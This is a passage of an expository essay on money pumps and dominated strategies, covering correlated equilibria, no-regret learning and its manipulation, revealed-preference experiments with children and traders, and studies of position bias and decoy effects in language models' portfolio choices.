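A column player who chooses right may have coherent credences and expect the row player to make a mistake. If the row player does, the column player wins 1 from the observer, but the observer takes 2 from the row player and still profits from the pair.

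Eliminating dominated strategies doesn't always protect the group. Nau and McCardle take another game from the economist Douglas Bernheim:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

No strategy here is dominated, because each is the best reply to one of the other player's strategies. Top is the best reply to right, which is the best reply to bottom, which is the best reply to left, which is the best reply to top. Further layers of reasoning only repeat this cycle.

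Suppose the row player expects right and chooses top, while the column player expects top and chooses left. Each may be individually coherent, but both think they can outguess the other. An observer who has bet one unit on each comparison of a player's chosen strategy with the unchosen ones collects 12 from the row player and pays the column player 9, for a profit of 3. With the same kind of bets against top, bottom, left and right, she makes 3 if both players choose one of these strategies, 1 if only one does, and nothing if they choose middle and centre, so she never loses.

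Nau and McCardle proved that the observer can't make a sure profit from a combination of strategies if and only if that combination has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator picks a combination of strategies at random, using probabilities everyone knows, and tells each player only their own part. This is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying. The players don't need an actual mediator, or even precise credences, as long as their choices fit some arrangement of this kind.

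Coordinating in this way can also raise the players' payoffs. In a four-by-four game in the same paper, each player gets 7 in the only Nash equilibrium but averages 7.5 in a correlated equilibrium.

However, a group that is safe from the observer may still do badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection is safe, because the observer can take 2 from anyone who cooperates. At those stakes, two cooperators would each still have 1 after paying her, while two defectors would each lose 3.

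The theorem also depends on players accepting bets that hold everyone else's choices fixed. An evidential decision theorist might cooperate because she expects a player who thinks like her to cooperate too. Cooperating doesn't commit her to accepting a bet that is certain to lose 2, and she could reasonably refuse it.

### Learning from regret

Working out an equilibrium in advance can be very hard. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game in a reasonable time. But simple learning rules can bring players close to a correlated equilibrium if they play the same game repeatedly.

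These rules are designed to keep a player's regret small. External regret is how much more the player would have earned by choosing the best single action in every round, if everyone else had made the same moves. Swap regret is how much more the player would have earned, with the others' moves again unchanged, by replacing each action, wherever it appeared, with its best substitute. A player has no regret of a given kind if the average regret per round shrinks to zero or below, whatever the others do.

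A learner needs randomness to achieve this against every opponent. An opponent who can predict a deterministic learner may be able to give it nothing in every round, even though some fixed action would have earned at least half of the maximum. A common solution, exponential weights, gives higher probabilities to actions that would have earned more so far. With rewards between 0 and 1, three actions and 1,000 rounds, a suitable version has an expected external regret of at most about 0.07 per round.

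Two players can both have no external regret while playing only strictly dominated actions, as Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) show in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*. In a game like theirs, two players each earn 1 if they both choose A or both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Each action also has an inferior version that counts as the same choice but always earns 0.1 less. If both players choose inferior A in odd rounds and inferior B in even rounds, each earns 0.9 every round. Any fixed action would have averaged at most about 0.5 over many rounds, so neither player has external regret.

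| What one player does while the other's moves stay the same | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Alternate between inferior A and inferior B | 0.9 |
| Always choose A | 0.5 |
| Always choose B | 0.5 |
| Replace inferior A with A, and inferior B with B | 1.0 |

No single action would have done better than alternating, so the players have no external regret. But each could have gained 0.1 per round by making both replacements, so their swap regret is 0.1.

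Ordinary learners don't necessarily behave so badly. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also show that in two-player games, a large class of no-regret learners abandons strictly dominated actions. When there are actions these learners regret not having played more often, they choose only among those.

A learner with no swap regret avoids dominated actions, and showing this requires no other assumptions about the learner. If an action always earns at least 0.1 less than another action, each use of it adds at least 0.1 to the learner's total swap regret. A learner with an average swap regret of 0.001 can therefore have used it in at most 1 per cent of rounds.

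Swap regret also measures a player's exposure to Nau and McCardle's observer. When the observer bets against an action, her profit is exactly what the player would have gained by replacing it. If every player's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the observer's average profit for any fixed set of stakes also shrinks to zero, and the overall pattern of play approaches a correlated equilibrium.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both kinds of learner come to defect in nearly every round, because regret is calculated as if the other player's moves were fixed. Against a player who punishes any defection forever, a learner that had cooperated would have a regret of 2 per round, even though defecting would have provoked the punishment.

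Outsiders may prefer that players avoid dominated actions. Hartline describes two sellers who could both keep their prices high even though a low price is the dominant action in each round. A regulator could protect customers by requiring sellers to use pricing algorithms with low regret.

### What an opponent can gain from a learner

An opponent can sometimes steer a learner even if the learner has no dominated actions. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compare the opponent's earnings with the Stackelberg value, which is the most the opponent could earn in one round by committing to a possibly random strategy and letting the learner choose its best reply.

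An opponent can earn almost this much per round against any learner with no external regret and no weakly dominated actions, by using much the same strategy throughout. The opponent can't earn significantly more per round in the long run if the learner has only two actions or no swap regret, or if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

But many common learners favour whichever action would have earned the most so far, and an opponent can exploit this in some games with three actions. In this version of Deng and colleagues' example, the opponent chooses the row and the learner the column.

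| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the opponent commits to choosing bottom more than half the time, the learner replies with middle and the opponent loses 2. If the opponent chooses bottom half the time or less, no reply gives the opponent more than 0 on average.

Suppose instead that the opponent plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500, and that the learner always chooses the action with the highest total so far.

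| Rounds completed | Total for left | Total for middle | Total for right | What the learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Continues with left |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Switches to right |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | Game ends |

The opponent gains 2 in each of the last 495 rounds, or 990 in total, while the learner breaks even. No single action played throughout would have earned the learner more than 0, so it has no external regret. But middle would have earned 1 in each of the 495 rounds in which the learner played right, so its total swap regret is 495. A learner that tracked swap regret would have noticed that middle was better soon after switching to right.

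The learner lost the chance to respond to its opponent's change of strategy. The 990 wasn't money taken from the learner, which could have guaranteed itself only 0 by always choosing right. In other games, the opponent does take money from the learner. For example, Hartline reports that a seller can take the whole benefit of trade from a buyer who uses this kind of learning rule.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient for protection in ordinary two-player games. If a learner lacks it, an opponent can earn well above the Stackelberg value in some game.

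This protection may take a long time to work. In one of Hartline's examples, the opponent gains 1 if the learner chooses left, but the learner would have gained 0.01 by choosing right. The Stackelberg value is 0, yet an average regret of only 0.005 lets the opponent earn 0.5 per round.

Learners need stronger guarantees in games with private information or several moves. *Profile Swap Regret, Manipulability, and Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang, 2026) describes a form of regret for such games that an efficient algorithm can minimise. It is less demanding than full swap regret but still prevents manipulation.

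The number of learners matters too. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an opponent facing two learners earns less than the Stackelberg value.

A stronger regret guarantee can also lower a learner's own reward. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), in some games against an opponent with no swap regret, choosing an algorithm that guarantees no swap regret is weakly dominated by choosing one that guarantees only no external regret. An agent's moves affect what the other learner does later, and an algorithm designed to minimise regret ignores this influence.

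### Sophisticated agents in groups

Agents that learn from the same history can also interfere with one another. In the preprint *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied groups of seven agents competing for a resource with room for between one and six of them. In each round, every agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. If there is enough room, those that try gain 1 and the others lose 1. If too many try, the payoffs are reversed. Neither option dominates the other, so a group can overload the resource without any agent following a dominated strategy.

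Each agent in the simplest group independently decides at random whether to try, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. In the more sophisticated groups, agents use different small language models to predict demand and learn how far to follow the predictions. In the most sophisticated group, they also form factions with similar agents.

When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest group overloaded the resource least often. With room for two, for example, agents that decide by independent coin flips overload it in about 32 per cent of rounds. When there was room for more than about 60 per cent of the agents, the two most sophisticated groups had almost no overloads.

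Johnson's explanation is that learning agents come to act in blocs. Independent choices partly cancel out, but blocs make demand swing more widely, which risks overloads when the resource is scarce. With factions, the seven agents usually split into two blocs of three and one agent on its own. This limited the swings, so it reduced overloads when the resource was scarce but slightly increased them when it was plentiful.

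Some individuals did well while the group did badly. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents in the faction-forming group who tended to follow their model's predictions won 84 per cent of the time, but the resource was overloaded in about 92 per cent of rounds.

Johnson gives the simplest agents an advantage by setting their probability so that average demand equals capacity, whereas the learning agents have to find a good way to behave. The simplest agents' success may therefore show the value of a well-chosen rule more than the value of simplicity. "Sophistication" here means variety, learning and factions, not better reasoning about other agents. The models had only 124 to 410 million parameters, and most of the experiments used seven agents, although the main pattern also appeared with 11 and 15.

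Johnson's evidence on larger models comes from a companion study, Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026). The study used GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Johnson reports that the larger, more capable models coordinated worse. The study also cites earlier work in which agents that reasoned alike made the same choices at the same time, so they alternately overcrowded and underused a resource.

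## What has been measured in people and language models

Johnson measured how well groups of agents shared a resource. Testing whether individuals who reason better follow fewer dominated strategies is harder, because experimenters can't observe what each individual wants. They can count how often people or models choose an option that is plainly worse than another on the same list, or collect many choices from one individual and look for conflicts among them.

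### Scoring consistency from choices

To explain how choices can conflict, *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) uses an example in which a child picks one bundle of juice boxes and bags of potato chips from each of two lists.

| List | The child takes | She could have had |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 juices, 2 bags | 2 juices, 4 bags |
| Second | 2 juices, 3 bags | 4 juices, 2 bags |

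On the first list, she takes 3 juices and 2 bags and turns down 2 juices and 4 bags, which is better than 2 juices and 3 bags. She therefore seems to prefer 3 juices and 2 bags to 2 juices and 3 bags. On the second list, she takes 2 juices and 3 bags and turns down something better than 3 juices and 2 bags, which implies the opposite preference. No utility function that increases with both goods fits both choices.

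If she received both bundles she chose, she would have 5 juices and 5 bags. The two bundles she turned down would have given her 6 of each, so her choices together form a dominated strategy if she cares only about the totals.

Economists call the general rule the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. A person reveals a preference for one bundle over another by choosing it when the other, or something better than the other, was available. A chain of such choices also reveals a preference for the first bundle over the last. She violates GARP if she chooses the less preferred bundle when something better than the preferred one was available. Building on work by Sydney Afriat, Hal Varian proved in 1982 that choices obey GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function fits them.

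Afriat's efficiency index measures how much of a budget inconsistent choices waste, which a count of violations doesn't show. To compute it, researchers shrink every budget by the same fraction until the conflicts disappear. Every bundle on the first list costs 8 tokens when juice costs 2 and a bag of chips costs 1. Bundles on the second list also cost 8 tokens, but with those prices swapped. The child's second choice implies that she prefers 2 juices and 3 bags to what she took from the first list. That bundle would have cost only 7 tokens at the first list's prices, so she wasted an eighth of her budget and her index is 0.875.

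Other measures give the same choices different scores. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes two of them. The Varian index shrinks each budget separately and takes the average. The child scores 0.94 because shrinking one budget is enough. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest fraction of the choices that are consistent with one another, which is 0.5 for her. Computing this index is NP-hard, so with many choices it can be as difficult as some of the consistency checks described earlier.

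*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the efficiency index can also miss a violation completely. Suppose the child again takes 3 juices and 2 bags from the first list, although 2 juices and 4 bags would have cost the same. Later, with 10 tokens and the second list's prices, she spends all 10 on 2 juices and 4 bags, although 3 juices and 2 bags would have cost 7. These choices violate GARP, but her index is still 1, because even the smallest cut to the first budget would have made 2 juices and 4 bags unaffordable and removed the conflict.

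A perfect score doesn't show that someone chose well, either. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their experiment on economics graduate students and faculty, who knew the theory. Most of them picked bundles from the ends of the lists because they knew this would ensure consistency. They said afterwards that avoiding embarrassing violations had mattered more than getting the snacks they liked.

### Age and mathematical ability

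The main experiment compared 31 second graders (about 7 years old), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 undergraduates (about 21). Each participant chose one bundle of snacks from each of 11 lists, which had three to seven bundles each. They had 30 seconds for each list, then went through all the lists again and could change their answers. The experimenters picked one list at random, gave each participant a last chance to change their choice from it, and handed over the snacks they had chosen.

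| Group | Average number of violations | Average efficiency index | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Sixth graders | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Simulated random choice | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

Even the youngest children were far more consistent than chance. The number of violations halved between ages 7 and 11, then hardly changed over the next ten years, although the undergraduates were a more academically selected group than the children. The share of the budget wasted, measured by the efficiency index, changed much less, from about 7 per cent among second graders to about 6 per cent among undergraduates.

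This doesn't show that consistency stops improving at age 11. The undergraduates may have cared less about potato chips, and a harder test might have separated the older groups. The difficulty of the test matters. Harbaugh and colleagues report that only 9 per cent of 142 college students violated the revealed-preference axioms when James Andreoni and John Miller asked them to divide money between themselves and someone else under eight budgets. When Reinhard Sippel asked 42 students to choose among eight goods under ten budgets, 57 per cent violated GARP.

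The same caution applies to the suggestion that animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. In one set of experiments, 87 per cent of rats and 81 per cent of pigeons took less of a food when its price rose and their income rose enough to compensate. But an animal can pass this test and still violate GARP in other choices, so these figures can't be compared with those for people.

Harbaugh and colleagues also had mathematics scores for 37 of the sixth graders. Children who scored two standard deviations higher had about 25 per cent fewer violations, but the standard error was larger than the estimated effect, so the study can't rule out a strong relationship or none at all. Even a statistically significant correlation would not have shown that mathematical ability made the children more consistent.

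Reasoning about an order and choosing consistently may also be different skills. Psychologists test the first with questions such as "If Ted is older than Bill and Bill is older than Jim, who is oldest?" Children seem to learn to answer these between the ages of about 7 and 9. Harbaugh and colleagues think a child could do badly on these questions and still avoid circular choices, presumably because a child who knows what she likes doesn't need to deduce it.

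When given the chance to reconsider, second graders changed an average of 2.0 choices, and those who changed more ended with fewer violations, allowing for how many they started with. Sixth graders and undergraduates changed fewer choices, and their changes had no significant effect on the number of violations. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest that the older participants who changed their minds had no strong preferences between the bundles.

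### Whether losing money cures preference reversals

GARP tests can show that a person's choices are inconsistent, but they don't expose the person to an exploiter. Experiments on preference reversals come closer to a real money pump. They use two bets, a long shot with a small chance of a large prize and a safer bet with a large chance of a small prize. Many people choose the safer bet over the long shot but put a higher price on the long shot.

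Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, used a long shot with a 19 per cent chance of £18 and a safer bet with an 81 per cent chance of £4. Suppose someone would pay £4 for the long shot and would sell the safer bet for £3, but prefers the safer bet in a direct choice. An exploiter can make three trades:

1. Sell her the long shot for £4.
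2. Offer to exchange it for the safer bet, which she accepts.
3. Buy the safer bet back for £3.

She is £1 poorer and holds neither bet.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found that preference reversals happen mainly because people answer differently depending on how they are asked, and that circular preferences don't adequately explain them. In particular, people overprice long shots, because they give more weight to the size of the prize when they name a price than when they choose. Someone might therefore price a long shot at £4 but choose £3.50 in cash over it. An exploiter who asked her for prices could take advantage of this, but perhaps not one who only let her choose.

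Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, tested whether exploiting people's preference reversals changes their behaviour. According to Loomes and colleagues, participants whose choices and prices conflicted had to make a cycle of trades that lost them money. They quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and continued to do so with new pairs of bets.

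Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found in 2003 that the lesson carried over to hypothetical choices about outcomes such as seeing a grizzly bear. People changed mainly by putting lower prices on the long shots. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren obtained similar effects by explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples, without taking any money. Afterwards, people also put lower prices on other unlikely prizes. An explanation can therefore reduce exposure even if people haven't lost anything. But the participants may only have learned not to overprice long shots, which would not protect someone with Allais preferences from the schemes described earlier.

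Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about ordinary markets from these experiments. In the laboratory, people lose money within minutes of making the mistake and can easily see the connection. Outside the laboratory, transparent money pumps are rare except in confidence tricks, and people probably avoid those with simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited offers. Such rules reduce exposure without making anyone's preferences more consistent.

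### Repeated markets without an exploiter

To find out what people learn from ordinary trading, Loomes and colleagues had 175 students trade the two bets in groups of five or seven. Each group held separate auctions for buying and selling each bet, and repeated each auction six times. At the end, the students chose directly between the two bets.

The price in a buying auction was the middle bid, and everyone who bid more bought at that price. The best strategy is to bid what the bet is worth to you. Suppose someone bids £5 for a bet that is worth £3 to her. If the price is £2, she would have bought it with a bid of £3 too, and if the price is £6, she doesn't buy it. Bidding £5 is therefore weakly dominated by bidding £3, but she loses money only if the price falls between £3 and £5.

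Using the middle bid also avoids a problem with earlier experiments. In a second-price selling auction, the price is set near the bottom of the asking prices. People tend to move their valuations towards prices they have seen, even when those prices tell them nothing about the bet's value to them, so they lower their asking prices in later rounds. Asking prices for long shots have more room to fall, so reversals can become less common even if nobody has understood the mistake. Loomes and colleagues point out that this effect was present in a 1996 experiment by Cox and Grether, in which preference reversals declined as the auctions were repeated.

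With the middle price, reversals did not decline.

| Conflict between choice and price | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet, asked more for the long shot | 49 | 42 |
| Chose the long shot, asked more for the safer bet | 10 | 19 |
| Chose the safer bet, offered more for the long shot | 39 | 41 |
| Chose the long shot, offered more for the safer bet | 10 | 12 |

The number of inconsistent students, out of 175, rose from 59 at the start to 61 at the end when measured by selling prices, and from 49 to 53 when measured by buying prices. The experiment can't show whether longer experience would help, because it lasted about an hour and each student chose between the bets only once.

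People also usually ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it, but this inconsistency shrank over the six rounds. By the last round, market prices in the buying and selling auctions no longer differed significantly, although individual students still asked for more than they offered.

Asking more to sell a bet than one would pay for it violates standard theory, but it doesn't expose anyone to a sure loss. As with bets on prime factors, it is a form of protection. The pump above works only if a person would pay more for the long shot than she would accept for the safer bet. Suppose she chooses the safer bet, but would sell it for £3.50 and the long shot for £5. Her selling prices conflict with her choice, but if she would pay only £3.20 for the long shot, the exploiter would lose 30 pence. Counting reversals therefore overstates exposure to this pump. If trading narrows the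 gap between buying and selling prices but leaves the reversals in place, it could make some people easier to exploit, even though we might expect markets to remove such weaknesses.

Field studies of sports-card traders are similarly mixed. According to Loomes and colleagues, John List found that the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced traders. But he also found that professional dealers directly violated dominance by showing the "more is less" effect, in which people value a collection less after someone adds to it.

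### Language models and clearly better options

Researchers have begun to give language models the same kinds of tests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and what the choices are about. The theory is also hard to apply to language models because it describes one agent choosing within explicit budgets, and a language model has no obvious equivalent of a budget.

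Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between investment portfolios instead of using budgets. In each prompt, they gave the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) of two portfolios and asked for a one-letter answer, A or B. For models with public weights, they measured the probability of each letter directly. For most of the others, they repeated the question many times.

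The study tested 12 models in June 2026, all set to answer without reasoning at length first. Seven were open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The study therefore leaves out the most capable models now available.

In every pair where one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk, all 12 models favoured that portfolio. This gave them the maximum score on what Buchanan and Foster call monotonicity, but the result is weaker than it sounds.

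A portfolio with a higher average return and lower risk than another need not dominate it in the sense used so far. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and one portfolio returns 6 per cent in good years and 4 per cent in bad ones, while another returns 10 per cent in good years and loses 2 per cent in bad ones. The first has the higher average return and the lower risk, but the second does better in good years. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that an expected utility maximiser who likes risk could reasonably choose the riskier portfolio.

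The score also records only which answer is more likely. A model that chose the worse portfolio 49 per cent of the time would still get full marks. For each model, Buchanan and Foster fitted a formula that predicts its answers from the returns and risks. If a model picked its answers at random according to their probabilities, we can use its formula to estimate how often it would choose a portfolio with a return of 7 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 per cent over one with a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent.

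| Model | Monotonicity score | Estimated chance of choosing the worse portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 1.000 | Under 0.01% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 1.000 | About 2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.000 | About 24% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.000 | About 42% |

These figures are rough because the formula was fitted to pairs in which neither portfolio was clearly better, and they don't account for any preference for the letter A or B. Someone who always used the model's more likely answer would see none of these mistakes. But a company that randomly sampled one answer from the smallest Llama model for each choice could often end up with the worse portfolio, despite the model's perfect score.

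Circular preferences were rare. Buchanan and Foster had the models compare three portfolios in pairs and looked at cases where a model preferred X to Y and Y to Z. A model choosing at random between X and Z would then prefer X half the time. Eleven of the models preferred X at least 95 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86 per cent of the time, so in about one in seven of these cases it preferred Z to X, which made its preferences circular.

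### Order, decoys and wording

The models were much less reliable at ignoring details that should not matter. When both options were the same portfolio, an unbiased model would choose A and B equally often, but several models, including Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, almost always chose the same letter.

Buchanan and Foster say this has no economic consequence, because the user gets the same portfolio either way. But their other results show that order also affects choices between different portfolios. They showed each pair to the seven open models twice, with the positions swapped, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times.

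| Type of choice | Share decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return, the other lower risk | 14% |
| The model should find the two about equally good | 42% |

A model that picks whichever of two similar portfolios is listed first could be exploited. Someone could offer to swap its portfolio X for Y, listing Y first, then offer to swap Y back for X, listing X first, and charge a small fee each time. The model would pay both fees and end up with X again. Buchanan and Foster didn't test such a scheme, and most of their scores would not detect the weakness, because they averaged each pair over both orders before scoring it. Averaging is sensible for estimating an underlying preference, but it cancels out the effect of order.

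The models' preferences between two portfolios also changed when a third, worse than both, was added. Such an option shouldn't affect how strongly a model prefers one of the original two to the other. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.920 for the smaller Llama model to 0.122 for Gemma 4. At 0.122, the odds between the original two portfolios change by a factor of about 15, which usually doesn't reverse a strong preference but can reverse a weak one.

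Wording could affect risk aversion more than the choice of model does. Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's risk aversion and found that the most cautious model was nearly four times as averse as the least cautious. When they presented the same portfolios to the smaller Llama model in a compact format with less conversational text, its estimated aversion fell to about a sixtieth of its earlier value. An exploiter who controls the wording could perhaps sell such a model a risky portfolio under one description and buy it back for less under another.

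### Larger models and longer reasoning

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models generally score higher on rationality. The benchmark tests dominated choices directly by measuring how often a model defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and how far it bids from its true valuation in a second-price auction, where any other bid is weakly dominated. But it also covers logic puzzles, attitudes to risk, and questionnaires that ask models how much they enjoy thinking, so a model can improve its overall score without following fewer dominated strategies. The models tested include GPT-4o and older ones such as Llama 2, so the results are a poor guide to current systems.

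Buchanan and Foster didn't set out to study size, but their sample contains three pairs of smaller and larger models from the same family.

| Smaller and larger model | Consistent rankings of three portfolios | Stability when a useless option is added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion parameters | 0.994 → 1.000 | 0.920 → 0.763 |
| Qwen 3, 8 and 14 billion | 0.957 → 0.983 | 0.644 → 0.322 |
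| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.586 → 0.301 |

In each of the three pairs, the larger model ranked options at least as consistently as the smaller one, but its preferences shifted more when a useless option was added. Three pairs are too few to establish a trend, and part of the decline in stability may come from how the score works. A model that is nearly indifferent between all portfolios can score well on stability because it has only weak preferences for a useless option to change. The smaller Llama model scores well on stability but would choose a clearly worse portfolio about 42 per cent of the time.

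The same problem affects the test with two identical portfolios. Gemma 4 had the lowest possible score and the smaller Llama model had the highest of the 12 models. But when the models chose between a higher return and a lower risk, position decided only 4 per cent of Gemma 4's choices and 14 per cent of Llama's. Gemma 4 had a strong position bias when nothing else distinguished the options, but its preferences were usually strong enough to outweigh it.

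Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, which increased the effect of position on their choices. We can express each model's bias as the extra risk-adjusted return needed to offset it.

| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4.5 points towards A | 14.4 points towards A |
| Ministral 3, 8 billion | 3.9 points towards A | 6.4 points towards A |
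| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.9 points towards A | 8.2 points towards A |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 1.0 point towards A | 1.9 points towards B |

Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to returns, but it increased the influence of position even more. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written explanations may rationalise the bias instead of correcting it. A model that leans towards A when it starts writing may then produce reasons for A. The result is evidence that extra reasoning doesn't automatically remove an inconsistency. It doesn't show the same for large models trained to reason, which might check both orders or notice that they were relying on position.

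### Training for consistency

Training can remove some of these weaknesses when it targets them. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of the smaller Llama model, one to be almost indifferent to risk and the other more averse to it. The training rewarded choices that matched a specified utility function and penalised circular rankings, bias towards a position, and changes caused by a useless option.

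| Version of Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Equal treatment of identical portfolios | Consistent rankings | Stability when a useless option is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Trained to be almost indifferent to risk | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| Trained to be more averse to risk | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.800 |

Both copies closely matched their target attitudes to risk on pairs of portfolios they had not seen in training, and both almost stopped favouring portfolios because of their position. The copy trained to ignore risk improved on all three measures. But the more risk-averse copy ranked portfolios less consistently than before. Its rankings were circular in 5 of 120 sets of three portfolios, and a useless option affected its choices more than it had before training.

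This partly supports Yudkowsky's prediction that optimisation will remove incoherence that is easy to find. The designers knew which faults to look for and could measure them, yet removing one fault left others in place or made them worse. The tests also covered only portfolio choices, so they don't show whether the trained models would be more consistent in other kinds of choices.

### Single choices and sequences of trades

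Buchanan and Foster put each question to the model in a separate session, so it had no record of its earlier choices and couldn't predict later offers or keep to a plan. Memory, prediction and planning can protect an agent even when its preferences are inconsistent or incomplete, as memory did for the person who couldn't rank the egg and the album.

The forced choice between A and B also hides any gaps in a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster report a "completeness" score, but it measures how likely the model is to answer with one of the permitted letters. A model that always answers A or B gets the highest score even if it has no preference between the portfolios.

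Asking separate questions can also make a model look less exploitable than it is. A model that always recognises the better of two visible portfolios may still accept a series of exchanges that each look reasonable but together lose money. The sophisticated chooser with Allais preferences would pass a test of visible dominance and still pay an exploiter to go away. To measure exposure to that kind of scheme, an experimenter would have to make the offers in one continuous session, tell the model what was coming, and let the exploiter choose the order and wording. Chu and Chu's participants at least had to trade in cycles with real money, while in Buchanan and Foster's study the result of one choice never carried over to the next.
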